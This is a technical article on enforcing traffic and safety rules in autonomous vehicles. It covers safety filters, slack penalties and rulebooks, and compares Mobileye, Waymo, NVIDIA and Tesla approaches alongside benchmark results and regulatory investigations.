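That last braking manoeuvre does not have to pass the admission check, so the paper acknowledges that it carries less assurance than a verified trajectory. Braking is usually sensible when nothing else is available, but a car that brakes halfway across a junction may stop in the path of crossing traffic. Pek and colleagues' method avoids this by verifying the fallback before the car needs it. *AutoAgent0* can search for a way out of more kinds of dangerous situations, but its final fallback only attempts to reduce harm and is not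 proven safe.

Some systems with a "safety controller" do not enforce obstacle avoidance as a hard constraint. In *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues put an optimiser behind a neural network. The optimiser strictly limits steering, acceleration and the vehicle's state, but it only penalises approaching an obstacle, and it weighs that penalty against another for leaving the network's planned path. At a junction, the obstacle penalty is three times as strong as on an open road, and the path penalty falls to a third. The researchers report the best performance on a set of 42 simulated routes.

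A filter can also keep a car safe but leave it unable to finish its trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most filters check collisions, road edges and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. A turn can pass all these checks and still lead to a road from which the car cannot reach its next checkpoint without entering a restricted area or exhausting its remaining budget. The framework therefore tests whether each high-level command leaves the rest of the mission possible. This rule concerns usefulness, so a developer might reasonably enforce it less strictly than the rule against collisions.

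### Should the rule go inside or outside?

The difference between a filter and a constraint layer depends partly on how developers train the system. Krasowski and colleagues describe OptLayer, a 2018 method by Pham and colleagues. It projects a robot arm's movements onto a safe set, as a projection filter does, but it is also a constraint layer because training can take account of the correction.

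A filter, like a constraint layer, can work badly if developers add it only after training. The network may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects, leaving the car on its fallback much of the time. Training with the filter in place reduces this problem, as the benchmark results with a penalty for interventions showed. The filter does not need a usable gradient for this training, so it can contain a logic solver or a yes-or-no test that would be awkward to put inside a network.

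A layer usually changes the output less than replacement does, since many layers compute a nearby acceptable point. Replacement can discard a nearly perfect plan because of one small violation. But replacement outperformed projection in most rows of the drone benchmark, so a smaller correction at each step does not ensure better performance over a whole trip.

Both designs let engineers leave most of the network unverified, but engineers still have to trust whatever enforces the rule. With a layer, they have to trust the formula or solver, the rule, and the inputs that define the feasible set. A filter that plans ahead also needs a reliable model of the vehicle and other road users, and a working fallback. But it can enforce collision rules that a layer could express only if someone had already reduced them to limits on the output.

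An external filter can also have its own sensors. Krasowski and colleagues stress that a filter's guarantee holds only if perception errors stay within known bounds. In the system of Zhou and colleagues, the safety controller gets its obstacle map from the same network that proposes the path. If that network misses a pedestrian, it may plan a path through the person, and the safety controller will not detect the danger. A filter with a separate radar might catch the mistake.

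## What happens when the rules conflict or cannot all be kept?

Strict enforcement needs at least one output that satisfies all the rules, and in ordinary traffic there is sometimes no such output. Suppose a delivery van has stopped at the kerb on a street with one lane in each direction. The van leaves 1.5 metres of the lane free, but the ego vehicle is 1.8 metres wide. The car may not cross the solid centre line, and it must keep 1 metre from parked vehicles. It cannot reverse because a cyclist is close behind, and it may not stop in the lane and obstruct traffic.

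Each of these rules is sensible, but the car must break one of them. It has to cross the line to pass the van, and it obstructs the street if it stays where it is.

### What the software does with an empty feasible set

Let y be the distance in metres by which the car's left side crosses the centre line as it passes the van. The line rule requires y ≤ 0. Keeping 1 metre from the van requires y ≥ 1.3. No value of y satisfies both, so a projection has no nearest acceptable point to return.

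A conventional solver will usually report that the problem has no solution, and the car then needs another plan. Other methods make the failure harder to notice. Suppose one rule requires an output of at least 1.3 and another requires at most 0. A program that projects onto each rule in turn alternates between 0 and 1.3 and returns whichever value it reached last. HardNet-Aff's formula turns a raw output of 0.5 into 0.8, which breaks both rules, and gives no warning. Min and Azizan assume that such conflicts do not occur. The proof in *HardNet++* that violations shrink towards zero also requires that some output satisfy every rule.

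Some conflicts arise only because the planner does not look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that obeys every rule within its short planning horizon until it is too close to a traffic sign to avoid a violation. A planner with a longer horizon would have slowed down earlier. Looking further ahead would also help with the cyclist behind the ego vehicle, but not with a conflict caused by a narrow lane.

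### Paying to break a rule

The most common remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity that loosens a limit at a price. The line rule becomes y ≤ s₁, and the clearance rule becomes y ≥ 1.3 − s₂. The optimiser may choose any slack of zero or more, but it has to minimise

s₁² + ρs₂²,

where ρ is the price of breaking the clearance rule relative to the line rule. The solution is y = 1.3ρ/(1 + ρ). With equal prices, the car crosses the line by 65 centimetres and passes the van with a gap of only 35 centimetres, so it breaks both rules when it could have broken just one. A price of 99 gives y = 1.287, which is still 1.3 centimetres too close to the van.

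A small violation remains because the slack is squared, and the square of a tiny violation adds almost nothing to the objective. If the optimiser minimises s₁ + ρs₂ instead, any ρ above 1 gives exactly 1.3, so the car keeps the full metre from the van. A linear penalty with a large enough weight satisfies a rule exactly whenever that is possible.

Many engineers square the violations anyway because solvers handle squared penalties more reliably. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that does this, developed at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck. The planner sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalty weights run from 10⁸ for safety to 1 for efficiency, so a safety violation of 0.001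 is penalised as heavily as an efficiency violation of 10. The planner can therefore still accept a small safety violation in exchange for a large enough gain in efficiency.

Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard in this planner, so even the collision rule can be relaxed. In 150 recorded traffic scenes replayed in simulation, the planner relaxed its route rule in about 17% of time steps, its road-edge rule in 4.9%, its collision rule in 2.5% and its speed rule in 1.6%. Relaxing the collision rule means entering a safety distance, which need not lead to a crash. The planner logs how far it breaks each rule so that an engineer can check its choices afterwards, but Hajieghrary and colleagues do not claim that it is formally safe.

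Safety filters can also require more braking than the car can deliver. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore adds slack to a control barrier function, which lets the controller violate the rule at a penalty. If the rule requires braking at 7 m/s² and the car can manage only 5, no penalty can make it brake harder. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) makes this point about robots with limited deceleration and compensates with a larger safety margin. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) states the dilemma more generally: with slack, the optimiser always finds a command but may lose the safety guarantee, and without slack it may find no command.

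One way to limit the damage is to loosen as few rules as possible. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) does this for uncrewed boats, which wind and currents can push too close together. It adds slack only to the constraints that cause the conflict and penalizes that slack heavily, so the boat steers hard back towards safety.

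### Rulebooks

Numerical penalties for breaking rules allow any rule to be traded off against any other. A rulebook instead puts the rules in an order of priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score. An outcome covers the movements of everyone in the scene. A score of zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. Censi and colleagues advise against scores that are only 0 or 1, because a car that has to exceed the speed limit would then get the same score however far it exceeded it. They prefer to multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest using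 the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as it can.

Least-violation planning scores every outcome and treats none as infeasible, so the planner can look for the least bad one even if all of them are terrible.

The priorities form a pre-order, so one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or two rules can be incomparable because the rulebook doesn't rank them against each other. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more than x does. When the rules form a single list, the planner compares scores on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if there is a tie, as in alphabetical order.

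Three trajectories for the street with the van all avoid a collision and keep 1 metre from the van. In this example, the car should stay at least 1.5 metres from the cyclist.

| Trajectory | Metres too close to the cyclist | Metres over the line | Seconds stopped in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Let the cyclist go by, then cross the line | 0 | 1.3 | 5 |
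| Cross the line at once | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

The cyclist's safety should clearly rank first. Crossing at once is the worst trajectory however the other two rules are ordered, because no saving of time can make up for endangering the cyclist. If the line rule ranks above obstruction, waiting is best and crossing after the cyclist has passed is second. The car would then wait whether the driver is gone for two minutes or two hours. If obstruction ranks above the line rule, crossing after the cyclist has passed is best and waiting is second.

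If the rulebook leaves the line and obstruction rules unranked, waiting and crossing after the cyclist are incomparable, so the planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom useful where the people writing the specification do not care about the details. Giving the two rules equal rank has the same effect until the developers combine them into one score. Suppose they count each metre over the line as 30 seconds of obstruction. Crossing then scores 44 seconds, so the car should wait only if it expects the van to leave within that time.

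Developers can refine a rulebook by ranking a pair of unranked rules, combining rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference the rulebook already had. A company could therefore write a base rulebook for all countries and add local details. The proof does not cover inserting a new rule near the top, where a new law to protect pedestrians would probably belong.

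### Relaxing the rules one group at a time

A rulebook ranks trajectories but does not produce them. To produce them, *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) combines a similar priority order with control barrier functions and realistic equations of motion. Its method requires that, for any two rules, either one outranks the other or both have equal priority.

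Their program first searches for a trajectory that keeps every rule. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-priority group of rules and tries again, while keeping violations small. With three groups, it next relaxes the middle group alone, then the lower two together, and relaxes the top group only if those attempts fail. It never relaxes the car's physical limits. In the worst case, N groups require 2ᴺ attempts, or 32 for five groups. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose a single optimisation with penalties for violations, partly because repeated solving takes too long for a planner that must replan ten times a second.

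Xiao and colleagues tested eight rules in three simulated scenes, and the ego vehicle could not keep all eight in any of them. The first scene had a moving car, a parked car and a pedestrian. The required distances grew with speed, so the ego vehicle had to slow down to keep its distance from both cars. Relaxing the lowest-ranked rule, a minimum speed, solved the problem. This also worked in the second scene, which had two parked cars and two pedestrians.

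The program can also judge a trajectory from another source by searching for a better one. In the second scene, the researchers drew a trajectory that came slightly too close to a pedestrian, left its lane and came too close to a moving car. The program rejected this trajectory after finding another that broke only the lane and minimum-speed rules. Because even a tiny improvement is enough for rejection, the researchers suggest adding a "provisional pass".

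The third scene resembles the street with the van. A parked car blocked the way, and someone had just got out of it. When only the minimum speed rule was relaxed, the ego vehicle stopped behind the car. Stopping broke no higher rule, so it was the best possible result under the stated priorities. But Xiao and colleagues thought stopping there might be undesirable, so they also relaxed the lane rule, and the ego vehicle drove around the car.

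The second trajectory was worse by their own definition. They had overruled the priority order because they did not like the result, which suggests that the order was wrong for that scene. Always ranking "stay in lane" above "keep moving" is reasonable when the delay is short, but it allows the car to wait forever.

### Lawful exceptions

Another way to resolve the conflict is to write the exception into the rule. Manas and colleagues describe a framework by Manas and Paschke in which a base rule forbids crossing a solid line and an exception allows it for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. Someone still has to define "stalled" and "with caution", but if the van qualifies as stalled, crossing the line no longer counts as a violation and the feasible set is no longer empty.

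The distinction between an exception and a justified violation matters for liability. Human drivers can sometimes plead necessity, a legal defence for someone who broke a law to prevent greater harm. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which expresses parts of the UK Highway Code in logic, treats the violation and the penalty separately, so a vehicle can break a rule and still be excused. It also notes that automated vehicles pose a particular difficulty because no driver is responsible for the decision to break the rule.

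An outside observer cannot easily tell a justified crossing of a lane marking from careless driving without a record of the reason. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) monitored 20 automated vehicles from research institutions in a Chinese competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. It found that 85% of them illegally crossed lane markings, including some double solid lines. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the figure does not show how often such vehicles break the rule on an ordinary trip.

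### Who decides the order?

Censi and colleagues think national regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities, with developers settling whatever the regulations leave open. One of their examples shows why the priorities should not be left to engineers alone. A car cannot stop in time and must hit either an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. That is probably right here. But under a strict order, the car would also choose a deadly crash that is someone else's fault over a light scrape that is its own. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits might accept this ranking, but the public might not.

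Researchers often decide for themselves which rules take priority. *DriveCombo* (2026), a test of how well models reason about conflicting traffic rules, puts pedestrians' lives first, then emergency vehicles, officers directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings, in that order. Much of this ranking follows existing law.

Another approach is to compare a proposed order with people's preferences. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalised 19 rules and sorted them into groups, because the individual rules could be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. It tested an order of five groups, with safety-critical rules first and rules on road layout second, on 92 scenes in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. This order agreed with the majority preference 80.9% of the time. The median annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so much of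 the remaining disagreement reflects differences between people.

Choosing a separate rule order for each scene raised agreement to about 86%, although safety-critical rules always ranked highest. In one scene, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to gain distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The researchers fitted each order to the preferences for its own scene, so the improvement may not carry over to new scenes. A car would also have to recognise which order applies.

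Majority preference is also a doubtful basis for safety rules, because most people might approve of a manoeuvre that puts a cyclist at risk to save time. It is more useful for choices such as whether to wait behind the van, where either option is acceptable if the road is clear.

### Is a relaxable rule still hard?

A rule that the car may break for a good enough reason is not a hard constraint, because a hard constraint must hold for every input. For example, "the car never crosses a solid line" is false if the rulebook permits even one crossing. However, the order of priority among the rules can still be strict. The guarantee then becomes "the car crosses a solid line only if every available trajectory that avoids crossing breaks a higher-priority rule". A program can check this for each decision, and the result does not depend on how much time crossing would save.

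The reply works for strict priorities but not for finite penalties, since a large enough benefit can outweigh them. Even with strict priorities, the new guarantee is weaker in two ways. First, the planner compares only the trajectories it has generated, so it may cross the line because it failed to find a lawful way past. Second, whether the car may cross depends on what its software perceives. If the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, a plain ban on crossing would make the car stop needlessly, but under the rulebook it would drive into the oncoming lane.

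A strict order can also give too much weight to tiny differences. If clearance from the cyclist always comes first, a plan that leaves one millimetre more clearance beats one that avoids a minute of obstruction, even though the sensors cannot measure a difference that small. Developers can prevent this by giving all clearances beyond a set distance the same score of zero, as in the table above.

It seems sensible to enforce unconditionally only the rules that the car can always keep, such as its steering limits, and to rank the rest by strict priority. Developers should describe each ranked rule by the conditional guarantee it provides.

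### When stopping is the last resort

If the system cannot find an acceptable way to continue, it usually tries to stop. It aims for a state that the standard SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, and the manoeuvre that leads there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a typical manoeuvre involves slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights, on the assumption that less movement means less risk.

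Whether stopping is safe depends on the road. A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 30 km/h but 126 metres from 120 km/h. A car that stops on a slow street is mostly a nuisance, but one that stops in a motorway lane just after a bend could cause a fatal crash. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that engineers do not usually consider a stop in a motorway lane safe. A car that has to stop there should try to rejoin the traffic or reach the hard shoulder. The shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop, and other drivers are more used to seeing stopped cars there, but a faulty car may swerve into another lane on the way.

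Pulling over can also be dangerous at low speed, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre should be called "minimal risk" only if the vehicle has first analysed its surroundings, and that even then the remaining risk may be unacceptable. A planner should therefore rank possible stops by the same priorities as any other trajectory, taking into account how long the car would block the road and who might run into it.

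## Do companies enforce strict rules in the cars they run?

Companies reveal much less about their safety checks than researchers do, and mostly in blog posts, financial reports and keynote speeches. Mobileye and Waymo say explicit rules limit what their learned planners may do. NVIDIA pairs a learned driving system with a conventional one. Tesla and Wayve rely mainly on end-to-end learning, and it is unclear what checks, if any, their cars apply to the network's output.

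### Mobileye

Mobileye trains its planner by reinforcement learning in simulation, on maps of real roads, and has told investors that its simulators can produce a billion hours of training overnight. RSS then limits what the trained planner may do. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye writes that RSS "constrains the driving decisions" in SuperVision, a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human watches the road. By the end of 2025, the company had delivered more than 350,000 SuperVision systems to Zeekr, Polestar and other brands. It also plans to use RSS in Chauffeur, which will let the driver look away, and in Drive, which will have no driver.

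Slides on RSS hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, describe the design as a "doer-checker". An AI-based planner proposes an action, and a checker tests whether the car is in danger and whether the action is safe. If the action fails the test, the checker overrides the planner and the car carries out the proper response instead. RSS covers collisions, though, and Mobileye advertises it as independent of local rules, so it would not stop a car from making an illegal U-turn on an empty road.

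Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) explains that RSS is left out of the learning because it contains safety principles that "don't need to be learned". In *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026), Mobileye says that a vision-language model advises the planner about unusual scenes but outputs no trajectories, and that "formal safety layers" govern safety-critical control.

On its safety methodology page, Mobileye sets a target of "zero events", meaning that the planner's decisions never cause an accident. This is the conditional guarantee of RSS, which doesn't cover perception errors. If the cameras and radar miss a cyclist and the car hits her, Mobileye counts the crash as a perception failure rather than a planning failure. For perception, the company aims only for a very long average time between failures. The page doesn't give the braking rates and response times that Mobileye uses for its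 cars. Since these values largely determine the safe gap, two cars that both "use RSS" can behave very differently.

### Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's planner as part of a large learned model. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. A third predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Developers can train all the parts together, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the lanes. Rules can refer to these outputs while the car is driving.

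A separate onboard validation layer then checks the trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. So the layer can overrule the planner, and it covers more kinds of rule than RSS does.

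But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. A learned checker may approve a trajectory it should have rejected. The provable filters that Krasowski and colleagues reviewed depend on a test that never accepts an unsafe action, and Waymo does not claim its layer meets this standard. Waymo does not explain in either post which traffic laws the layer covers, how much of the checking is learned, or what the car does after a rejection.

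It is also hard to judge how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but the foundation model that generates the trajectories also generates signals for validating them. If the layer relies on that model's list of objects, it would also miss any pedestrian the model missed.

### NVIDIA

NVIDIA sells its driving system to carmakers. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack", which provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The end-to-end system draws on Alpamayo, a family of models that interpret video and explain their driving decisions in words. The first Alpamayo model has 10 billion parameters. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that NVIDIA intends these models to serve as "teachers", from which developers make smaller models for the road, rather than to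 run directly in cars.

In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lists a "policy and safety evaluator" between Alpamayo and the classical tools. The evaluator may act as the decision module in a simplex architecture, but it is unclear which rules it applies and whether the classical stack always overrides Alpamayo when they disagree. NVIDIA's safety brand, Halos, does not resolve these questions, because it covers everything from chips and training to certification. NVIDIA describes guardrails at "design-time, deployment-time and validation-time", but only a guardrail that acts while the car is driving can stop a bad trajectory.

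### Tesla and Wayve

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as building networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The article mentions no separate checker in any of these systems, but that is weak evidence that none exists, since a company can call a system end-to-end even if it has a speed cap or an automatic emergency brake after the network.

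Tesla used explicit rules in the past, since its rolling-stop function had seven written conditions. It is unclear how many strict rules remained after Full Self-Driving moved to a single network in version 12, and whether any can override that network. The same questions are open for Wayve.

### The case for written rules

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that a purely end-to-end design does not meet the company's safety standard for a fleet as large as its own. He said that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a web page, cannot be reloaded after a mistake. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry would also favour Waymo, which has a head start of many years. Mobileye also has a commercial interest, because it sells products built on RSS.

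Mobileye's Shai Shalev-Shwartz and its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, have made the more technical argument. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), they showed that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one made of separate, meaningful parts. Ten years later they published a simpler calculation about rare scenes.

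Suppose a network trains on T examples, one at a time, and a certain rare scene makes up a fraction p of them. The scene pushes the network in the right direction about pT times. Meanwhile, common scenes push it in random directions, because a driver could correctly do several things and the data show only one of them. Random pushes partly cancel, so they build up in proportion to √T. Only a small part of each push, about 1/√d, affects what the network has to learn about the rare scene, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about

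pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network learns the scene reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes T = 1/(dp²) examples. If the scene occurs once in a million examples and d is 1,000, that is a billion examples, about a thousand of which show the scene. A scene ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many examples.

Traffic contains many rare scenes, some much rarer than others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, assume a particular pattern of frequencies and find that the error falls only as T^(−0.1), where T is the amount of data. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its value would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

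The figure of 10²⁰ is less certain than the argument behind it. The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer, and the exponent of 0.1 depends on how heavy the tail of rare scenes is. The paper cites the Chinchilla law, DeepMind's 2022 measurement of how language models improve with data, as support for an exponent below 0.1. But DeepMind's exponent for data was about 0.28, measured after subtracting an error that no amount of data removes. With 0.28, a hundredfold improvement takes about 14 million times as much data, which is still a lot but less than a trillionth of 10²⁰.

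The calculation also isn't an argument for hard constraints. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that it does not mean end-to-end learning can't work, and their remedy is better training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a motorcycle rider who has fallen and is lying in the road. The scene is so rare that a system could fail on it every time and still have an excellent average. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it puts almost no pressure on this failure. Mobileye's program Meteor looks for such failures, gives each kind a name, finds or generates many variations of it, and trains the network on them. The aim is to minimise

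max over s of E[loss on variations of s],

where s is a named kind of scene and E is the average over its variations. Taking the worst kind of scene makes the training concentrate on repeatable failures, and averaging within it keeps one mislabelled picture from dominating. A company with no rule layer at all could train this way.

The best argument for rules in rare cases is that they work without examples. Mobileye's collection of odd scenes includes an aeroplane on the road, and the formula for stopping distance applies to it exactly as it does to a lorry. Engineers can also read the formula, prove things about it, and change one number without retraining anything. But the formula still depends on a learned perception system to detect that something is there.

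### The case for learned judgement

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe the opposing view, which draws on Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a computer scientist, argued that general methods that improve with more data and computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Roads are too varied for anyone to write rules for every scene. On this view, developers should let the network learn everything from data and avoid hand-designed parts, which fail in situations they don't fit.

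Even Waymo accepts much of this. It used to have separate models for recognizing pedestrians, tracking cars and detecting when a light turned green, but found that this "modular spaghetti" became unmaintainable as the service grew. It now prefers a few large models, which learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors".

Waymo also gives an example of a case that rules miss, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear. Driving past breaks no traffic law and causes no collision, so a filter that checks only for those things would allow it. A model that has learned what fire is can turn the car around. A rule can also forbid the right action, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. A filter that enforces the red light without exception would keep the car stopped, so the developer has to write an exception, which needs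 a learned model to recognise the officer and her gesture.

An end-to-end network can also use details that a list of objects leaves out. A cyclist who glances over her shoulder may be about to turn, and a human driver would give her more room. A checker that receives only her position and speed cannot respond to the glance.

These examples are strong objections to planning by written rules alone but weaker objections to a filter, which leaves all the judgement to the network except where it intervenes. A car with a filter can still turn away from the fire and give the cyclist more room. The police officer is the harder case. A strict rule is worth having if the network would wrongly break it more often than the rule would block a correct action, or if wrongly breaking it is much more dangerous than wrongly obeying it. It is easy to believe that a rule on safe following distance meets this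 test, but doubtful that a ban on crossing a solid line does.

### Written and learned planners in simulation

Researchers have compared the two kinds of planner on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities. In its closed-loop tests, the planner's decisions move the simulated car, so mistakes can build up. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or use a simple formula to react to the car. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and other measures.

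PDM-Closed, a planner by Dauner and colleagues with almost no learning, won the nuPlan competition in 2023. It follows the centre of the lane. It generates 15 candidate trajectories from five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates each for a few seconds, and picks the best by hand-written criteria. It scored 93 with recorded traffic and 92 with reacting traffic, while the learned planners in the same comparison scored at most 73.

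By 2025, learned planners had nearly caught up. Diffusion Planner, by Zheng and colleagues, learns to produce trajectories much as image generators produce pictures. They also tested it with a hand-written refinement step that creates several shifted versions of the learned trajectory and selects the best. The "hard" scenes are ones where planners tend to do badly.

| Planner | Ordinary scenes, recorded traffic | Ordinary scenes, reacting traffic | Hard scenes, recorded traffic | Hard scenes, reacting traffic |
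|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (written rules) | 93 | 92 | 65 | 75 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 90 | 83 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement (hybrid) | 94 | 93 | 79 | 82 |

The hybrid did best in every column. PDM-Closed lost 28 points on the hard scenes with recorded traffic, as critics of written rules would expect. It cannot change lanes, so it cannot get around an obstacle that blocks its lane. But the learned planner scored lower than PDM-Closed whenever other traffic reacted, and in those tests the refinement step added 10 to 13 points.

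These scores support combining learning with rules, but they do not test hard constraints, because the refinement step chooses the best available trajectory even if all of them are bad. This step also uses criteria close to the benchmark's, which gives it an advantage. Every planner received the true positions of the other vehicles, so the tests left out the perception errors that limit any rule on a real road.

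### The investigation of Tesla

On 7 October 2025 the US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of traffic-law violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving switched on. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles. The violations include driving through red lights and, according to Electrek, crossing into opposing lanes.

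The number of incidents is uncertain. 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations* reports that NHTSA raised its count to at least 80, based on 62 complaints by owners, 14 reports by Tesla and four by the media, and gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to deliver data. In March 2026, when the investigation was still open, Electrek gave the figure as 58, which is probably the original count. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage, which can lead to an engineering analysis and a recall. NHTSA had just moved a different Tesla investigation, about crashes in poor visibility, to the engineering analysis stage.

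The incidents show that Tesla's system sometimes breaks traffic laws, but not how often. Eighty reports from 2.9 million vehicles could mean that violations are rare or that few owners report them. Full Self-Driving also requires a human supervisor, who may prevent some violations.

The counts also don't show whether a strict rule would have helped. A filter would stop the car if the network detected a red light but was going to drive through it anyway, but not if the system misclassified the red light as green. According to 32cars.ru, the regulator is reviewing how the system recognises signals and lanes, so its findings may eventually distinguish between the two causes.

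### Why crash data cannot settle the dispute

No public crash data isolate the effect of a rule layer. Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate it either, because the cars differ in almost everything else. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, have no driver, and operate only in certain areas. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and a human who can take over, and customers drive them wherever they like. The basic safety figures are also disputed. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation of Tesla's claims that its system is far safer than human driving, and complained of dangerous gaps in the regulator's data.

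A fair test would run the same cars on the same streets with the rule layer on and off. Waymo's fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the rate without the layer were 25% higher, the test would need about 420 million miles with the layer and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The fleet would take roughly four years to drive that far at its pace in the first half of 2026. If removing the layer doubled the crash rate, about 35 million miles in each condition would be enough. But a company that believes in its rule layer could hardly justify switching it off in public traffic.

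Companies could get part of the answer without that risk by recording every trajectory the layer rejects and simulating what would have happened had the car followed it. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react. Even without simulations, a published rejection rate would be useful, because a layer that rejects one trajectory per million miles cannot prevent many crashes, while one that rejects a trajectory every mile has a large influence on how the car drives.

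## Why can a car that follows its rules still be unsafe?

Crash totals cannot yet isolate the effect of a rule layer, but official records of individual failures give a good idea of what written rules fail to prevent. Sometimes the car applies a good rule to wrong information about the road. Sometimes the rules omit something important, such as people who cross where the law forbids it. A rule that is right in most situations can also be wrong in a particular one. And the software can fail to carry out a rule that its developers had already written.

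### Wrong inputs

A collision check cannot protect a pedestrian the car has not detected. In April 2026, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars failed on six occasions in Phoenix to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned motorway construction zones. A strict ban on entering closed ramps would not have helped, because the software had not detected that the ramps were closed.

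A hypothetical calculation gives a sense of how rare such mistakes have to be. Suppose that once in 100 hours a car meets a situation in which overlooking someone would kill them, and that perception overlooks the person in one such situation in 100,000. The rate of fatal failures is then

10⁻² × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or one every 10 million hours. That is 100 times Mobileye's target of 10⁻⁹. Better planning can't reduce it, since the planner never learns that the person is there. To meet the target, perception would have to overlook no more than one person in 10 million.

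If perception errors were the car's only danger, it would kill about a third as often as American drivers, who cause roughly 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Perception can therefore be good enough to make a car safer than human drivers and still be far too poor for the guarantee Mobileye wants.

### Do two sensor systems solve the problem?

Mobileye proposes redundant sensing. If two sensing systems can each detect any object, and their misses are independent, both would miss the same person once in 10¹⁰ dangerous situations. This would lower the rate of fatal failures in the example to 10⁻¹² per hour, a thousandth of the target rate.

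But bad weather can affect both systems at once, and if developers trained both on the same labelled recordings, both may have learned to ignore the same unusual object. Suppose that a share β of each system's misses has a cause that makes the other system miss too. If each system misses with probability p, the probability that both miss is about

βp + p².

With p = 10⁻⁵ and β = 1%, the first term is 10⁻⁷ and the second is 10⁻¹⁰. At one dangerous situation per 100 hours, the combined rate is about 10⁻⁹ per hour, so perception alone accounts for the whole target. Sharing one miss in a hundred makes the result a thousand times worse than if all misses were independent.

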